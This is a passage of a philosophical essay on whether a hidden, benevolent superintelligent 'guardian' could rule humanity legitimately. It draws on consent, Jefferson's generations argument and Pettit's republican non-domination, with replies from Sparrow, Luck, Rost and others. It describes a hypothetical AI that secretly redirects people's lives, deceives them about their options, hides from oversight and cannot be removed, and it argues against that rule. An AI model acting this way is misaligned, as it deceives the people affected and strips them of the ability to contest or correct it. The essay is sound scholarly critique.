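In the best version of the erased vote, the protector would reveal itself for a month every ten years, publish its full record and hold a new vote, after which everyone would forget again. For that month people would be much better informed than voters who remembered one vague ballot. However, they could not compare the record with their memories of the previous vote, so they would have to take the protector's word for what they had agreed to, and would not know if they had voted no and it had carried on anyway.

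### People born after the vote

Neither version obtains the consent of people who were not yet alive. In a 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and he thought it did not. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it without owning it outright, and that the dead have no rights over it. According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, he calculated a generation as nineteen years and proposed rewriting all laws, even constitutions, that often.

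Madison thought this wildly impractical. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he replied that the improvements made by the dead, such as the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. This is a fair point about a constitution, because the living can read and amend it, though Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how even a constitution fits with government by consent. The argument does less to justify the protector's rule, because a debt for peace does not give the protector permission to rule, just as Jones's debt for the well water gave no such permission.

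A simple model shows how quickly the voters would be outnumbered. Suppose the population stays constant, everyone lives to 80, and everyone aged 18 or over takes part. After *t* years, the surviving voters are aged between 18 + *t* and 80, so they make up (62 − *t*)/80 of the population and (62 − *t*)/62 of the adults.

| Years after the vote | Share of all living people who took part | Share of living adults who took part |
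|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 84% |
| 22 | 50% | 65% |
| 31 | 39% | 50% |
| 62 | 0% | 0% |

After 22 years, not far from Jefferson's nineteen, most living people would never have had a say. In general, if the mix of ages stays the same, this happens after a number of years equal to the median age minus the voting age. In a younger population with a median age of 30, it would take only 12 years.

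Those who voted *yes* would be outnumbered sooner. If 65% of voters of every age supported the protector, its supporters would become a minority of living people within six months and a minority of adults within 15 years.

If people remember the vote, each new adult can at least learn about it and take part in the next one. If people have forgotten it, nobody can ask new adults for their consent without telling them what everyone else has forgotten.

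### Terms for an authorization

A chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens with a passage in which Spinoza wrote that he knew of no king appointed without explicit terms. A public appointing a protector would need to set at least four terms. It would need to limit the *scope* of the protector's power, because consent without limits permits almost anything. It would need a fixed *duration*, because methods and purposes change, and regular *renewal*, because new people keep joining the public. It would also need a way to *revoke* the permission, perhaps after a delay, because people of sound mind can change their minds.

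| Term | If people remember the vote | If they forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | They can set limits, but somebody has to check that the protector keeps to them | They can set limits, but will not know what they are |
| Duration | Possible, if they name a calendar date for the end | They can name a date, but nobody will notice if it passes |
| Renewal | Possible | Only if everyone learns about the protector again each time |
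| Revocation | Possible, if somebody can confirm that the protector has stopped | Impossible between votes |

The date has to be a calendar date because people who do not know when the protector started cannot tell when "ten years from the start" falls. Renewal votes need not reveal whether the protector has begun, since the public can hold them on schedule either way. They may also change the result. When the Australian researchers emailed participants to say that their choices were about to become final, 43 people went back and made 219 changes.

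Scope and revocation are harder, because the public cannot inspect a protector it cannot identify or see whether it has obeyed an order to stop. Singh's directive suggests letting a proxy oversee the protector on the public's behalf. Twelve citizens chosen by lot could learn what the protector is, read its records and hold a switch that turns it off, while it stayed secret from everyone else.

The twelve would eventually need successors. If people remembered the vote, they could hold another lottery, but if they had forgotten it, nobody outside the group would know there were places to fill, so the twelve or the protector would have to choose who held the switch next.

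## Whether a kind hidden ruler still dominates

Suppose the lottery works, and twelve honest citizens hold a switch that turns the protector off. Everyone else still lives under a protector that can redirect their lives without their knowing it exists. Premise 5 of the guardian's argument is that hidden rule wrongs nobody once consent or a substitute for it is in place. Republican theorists, who take their name from the Roman republic, disagree because they hold that people lose their freedom simply by being in someone's power, however kindly they are treated.

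### The kindly master

Roman law distinguished the free citizen from the slave, who had a *dominus*, or master. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to turn this distinction into a modern theory. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's will, even that of "a benevolent other".

The main rival to Pettit's view is Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who may legally whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. Berlin's view implies that these slaves have a good deal of freedom. It also implies that a slave who studied the master's moods and learned to keep him happy would become freer over time, which seems wrong, although he would certainly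 be better off.

Berlin compared a free choice to a set of doors that must all be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut the doors at will. If there is one, people go through only because the doorkeeper lets them.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit set three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

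1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily,
3. its power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

The choices that matter most are the *basic liberties*, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs, which everyone can exercise at once without spoiling them for others. Pettit (2026) says in *Domination and Subordination* that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Deception counts as misrepresentation.

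By this definition the guardian does far more than the kindly master, who resembles it only when it does nothing. If the guardian arranges for a firm abroad to withdraw a job so that a woman will stay at home, it removes one of her options. If it also makes her believe that the job never suited her, it misrepresents that option too.

### What makes power arbitrary

Courts and tax offices also interfere with people, so the second condition, that the interference be arbitrary, has to distinguish them from masters. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if the agent could choose it at pleasure, without being forced to track the interests of those affected "according to their own judgements". A guardian might track people's interests perfectly and still interfere arbitrarily, because it tracks them by choice and nothing would force it to continue.

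In later work Pettit prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clearer name for the same idea, and warns against taking "arbitrary" to mean "unjust". The guardian therefore cannot refute the charge of domination by showing that its decisions are just, because domination depends on who controls those decisions.

Republican theorists disagree about what control requires. Frank Lovett holds that power is not arbitrary if effective rules reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows those rules. Others, including Pettit, want the people affected to control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. A guardian that bound itself by an excellent secret constitution would fail on either view, since nobody else would know the rules or be able to enforce them.

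Citizens control a state partly through elections and partly by contesting its decisions in the courts, the press and the streets. Because this control cannot give everyone the laws they want, Pettit proposes a *tough-luck test*, which requires that people who lose from a decision have reason to think they were merely unlucky, because the system that produced it answers to them as much as to anyone else. Hidden rule only appears to pass this test. The woman who lost the job will believe she was merely unlucky, but the hidden ruler decided against her and does not answer to her.

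### A friendly AI as a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control and people were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since asked how to make sure that a superintelligent AI would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not solve the problem, because people would still be like pets, free only as far as their owner allowed.

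Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master. It might interfere only when this served people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might ask people what they wanted and merely carry out their wishes. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but says that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to check it if it fails to convince them. In the last resort they must be able to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

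The AI might also be guaranteed never to *want* to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that it could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would still depend on what it wanted. They would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made such desires impossible. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would be a genuine agent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider doing AI research at all, though he allows that in some circumstances humanity should perhaps agree to become an AI's pet.

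The doubt about whether the guardian is an agent is the weakest part of the argument. As Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Nor would it help much if the guardian were a mere tool. Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that an AI system very likely has power over people if it can affect them substantially, could do otherwise, and is under nobody else's effective control. If people control the guardian, they hold the power, and its subjects have human masters they also know nothing about.

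### The same argument against God

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in the AI's place. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. God could interfere in any choice, and nobody could control or remove him. So we should not want God to exist. Luck borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, is therefore perfectly good, and may never intervene in the world. Each of Sparrow's points applies to this God at least as well as to a friendly AI.

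Many people, including some who do not believe in God, would like such a God to exist. To be consistent, they must reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. Perhaps we should want *optimal* freedom, the most freedom people can have while something keeps the power to interfere when that is right.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows rich and decadent on technologies it developed with a friendly AI, then plans to attack any alien civilization that might become a rival. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates humanity. Luck accepts that people there are less free but denies that this is bad, provided the AI is the right kind of agent. Luck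 is not confident that a real AI would be.

The example gives a good reason to let something stop an atrocity. It gives a much weaker reason to let a guardian manage people's careers, and the AI in the story has no need to hide. Luck's other example, parenthood, counts against hiding. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some arbitrary power over their children because without it children would lose the care and intimacy they need. But Gheaus wants parents to keep to the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can. A guardian held to that standard would have to give up every power and every secret it didn't need to do its good works.

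The comparison with God also leaves out the ruler's origin. Unlike God, whom nobody made, the guardian would exist only because somebody built it and put billions of other people under its rule. A person can hope that a good God exists and still deny that any engineer is entitled to build the guardian.

### When people could not contest it anyway

Sparrow and Luck both assume that people could not control a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether good institutions could give people that control. Rost imagines a much more favourable arrangement than hidden rule: a superintelligent system with a limited task, a constitution that lets human institutions suspend or dissolve it, and regular decisions about whether to renew its mandate.

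Rost compares a hidden ruler with institutions that already know more than the people who oversee them. A central bank understands monetary policy better than most legislators do, but legislators have their own economists, can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, and can change its mandate. The European Commission is checked by national experts, a parliament and a court. All these checks depend on someone being able to judge what the institution has done. If a system is far more capable than everyone who might judge it, they all fail at once. A formal power to override the system is little use to people who cannot tell when to use that power or make it work.

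Republican theorists usually try to remedy domination by reforming institutions. Rost argues that such reform has nothing to correct when the domination comes from the difference in ability itself. Pettit's theory was developed among people with roughly comparable minds, and it would need new work to explain what contesting a far more able ruler could mean.

One might object that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a ruler nobody can understand. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks, for example, largely satisfy the demand for accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but not that they are right for a being so unlike us. Rost accepts that a more permissive theory might be possible, but it would have to base legitimacy on something other than reasons citizens can follow, perhaps on good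 outcomes alone.

Lazar argues that power must not only serve justified ends but also follow proper procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace infected people's contacts. Apple and Google controlled the necessary software, and they chose a design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

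The guardian might use its power for very good ends, and might even have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardians could have. It would still fail on procedure, because the people it affects cannot learn its reasons, challenge them or remove it, and on authority, because nobody gave it any. Lazar allows that the good done might override such objections. That could excuse stopping a missile, but the objections would remain, much as Enoch's dictatorship remains a dictatorship however well it fits people's commitments.

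### What hiding changes

A master whom everyone knows about can control people without doing anything. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how a slave fits his behaviour to his master's interests because he expects the master to step in otherwise. In a discussion of Pettit, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* observes that people in this position watch their words and try to guess what the powerful want. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as cats and dogs do to their owners.

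The guardian's subjects don't pander to it, because they don't know it exists. They say what they think and make plans without wondering how it will react. This is a real benefit, and probably the best argument a republican could make for concealment.

A hidden guardian's rule may even look like freedom. Pettit's best-known test, the *eyeball test*, is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power. Sparrow takes the test to show whether people *feel* dominated, which is a good guide to whether they are, as long as they understand their situation. The guardian's subjects do not understand theirs. Pettit explicitly says that feelings do not settle whether someone is free, since a timid person with nothing to fear is free and a defiant person in another's power is not.

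The subjects of a hidden guardian only seem to pass the test. They seem to pass because "good reason" could mean a reason that people are aware of, and they have no evidence that anything is wrong. But Pettit considers someone who discovers only later that another agent had this kind of power over them, and he says this person will recognize that they were not fully free at the time.

Some republicans give evidence a larger role. *Being Free, Feeling Free: Race, Gender and Republican Domination* judges domination by the evidence available to its victims, to explain why members of oppressed groups who fear attack can count as dominated. It would be a mistake to conclude that people without such evidence cannot be dominated. If that were true, a master could free his slaves by hiding from them, which is no more plausible than Berlin's prisoner freeing himself by learning to like his cell.

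A kind hidden ruler still has the power to interfere, then, and concealment seems to increase it. Pettit measures domination partly by how easily and safely an agent can interfere. A known ruler that fixed an election would risk strikes and riots, but a hidden one risks nothing as long as it stays hidden. A hidden ruler also can't change what people do through threats or their guesses about what it wants. It has to remove options or mislead people about them, so instead of censoring themselves, people face more actual interference.

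People who do not know they are ruled lose the chance to resist. Mantzavinos, in a dialogue based on Pettit's writings, says that non-domination needs the "eternal vigilance" of citizens as well as a constitution that divides power. Joseph Priestley thought the American colonists were in servitude, although Britain governed them lightly, because a parliament that could take one penny from them could also take their last. The colonists were able to rebel because they knew who was taxing them.

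Concealment can deprive people of power over the guardian, though the guardian may answer that it is too powerful for anyone to contest, so hiding takes nothing from them. It hides because it expects people to resist, find ways around it or stop making the efforts its plans depend on. If they could do any of these things, they would have some power over it that concealment keeps them from using. If nothing they did could affect its work, it would have much less reason to hide.

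A hidden guardian could also defend its rule by pointing to the people it protects from one another, since republicans care about domination by husbands and employers as well as by states. It might secretly prevent every unfair dismissal in the country. The workers would be safer, but because they would not know it, they would still keep quiet in front of the boss. A publicly known labour law lets them speak up and gives them something to invoke if the boss objects.

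On republican terms, hiding makes the guardian's domination worse, although it makes it more pleasant to live under.

### Signing oneself into slavery

Even actual consent may not answer the complaint that a ruler dominates people. Suppose a man signs a contract making him the slave of a kind master for life. Mill would not have allowed this, but suppose the contract is valid. Perhaps the man can no longer complain that the master wrongs him, but he is still a slave, because the master may do as he likes with him, whatever the man later thinks of the arrangement. Pettit holds that a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even if that person welcomes it.

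In another of Pettit's examples, consent does prevent domination. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from drinking tonight, but he does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement by tomorrow. The slave also agreed to an arrangement but no longer controls it.

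In a second version of the story, Bob notices that Andrea is drinking too much and pockets the key without telling her. He means well, and he correctly predicts that she would have given it to him if she had thought of it. He would return it at a day's notice, but Andrea can't give notice because she doesn't know that anybody has the key. She has lost the control that made the original arrangement harmless. The guardian's subjects are in the same position, even if every one of them would have agreed.

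A public vote that people remember, with limits, an end date and a way to revoke it, would be more like Andrea's original arrangement. The twelve citizens with the switch are a harder case because, although they control the protector, everyone else depends on their goodwill unless the rest of the public can replace them.

Actual consent might still make domination permissible without ending it, since people may reasonably give up some freedom for safety. But they would have to make that decision themselves, as the slave did.

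### Critics of non-domination

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They judge someone's power by how likely that person is to use it. Suppose a perfectly steady guardian has one chance in a million of blocking a given person's plans this year, while an elected government has one chance in ten. By these probabilities, people are much freer under the guardian.

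Republican theorists reply that people can become safer by getting a kinder master or by reducing their master's power over them, and that only the second makes them free. This largely restates the disagreement. Someone who cares only about what will actually happen to them could fairly ask what they lose by being subject to a power that will almost certainly never be used against them.

Carter and Kramer's view favours only a guardian that hardly ever acts, and this one does use its power. They count the removal of an option as a loss of freedom, so they too would say that the woman is unfree to take the job abroad.

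Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes a different objection, that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. The people are free from domination by their government only if they are strong enough to resist it, but then they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. A guardian could add that its rule would only replace one master with a kinder one.

Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject the argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains the kind of answer republicans give. A class of students could drive out their professor if they all acted together, but the professor is not in their power because no student has reason to expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant is in the power of the diners and staff, because they can count on one another to remove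 him. It may be hard to say which groups are ready to act this way, but a guardian is a single agent and does not need anyone to join it.

Niko Kolodny's criticism helps the guardian most. He thinks the more serious complaint is about *subordination*, standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that this can happen only between natural persons who have a real relationship and notice the difference in power. An AI that nobody has heard of therefore would not subordinate anyone.

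Pettit points out that on Kolodny's account a master could end the subordination just by declining to use or endorse his power, while still holding it. Kolodny also accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, and claims only that subordination is more obviously objectionable. His view therefore makes the charge against the guardian less serious without dismissing it. If the secret came out and the guardian turned out to have human owners, Kolodny's complaint about subordination would apply to them as well.

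Even committed republicans need not think that avoiding domination outweighs everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community in which known and properly controlled rules regulate every detail of life. Nobody there is dominated, but few people would want to live there. People might likewise accept some domination to avoid a nuclear war.

People may not have to accept a dominating guardian to be protected from nuclear war. A device that could only disable nuclear missiles would not dominate anyone in the sense that most concerns Pettit, because launching a missile is not a basic liberty, since people could hardly all exercise it at once. A guardian that could do anything, but chose only to disable missiles, would dominate everyone. If the device were enough to prevent nuclear war, the danger of such a war would be no reason to put people under the guardian.
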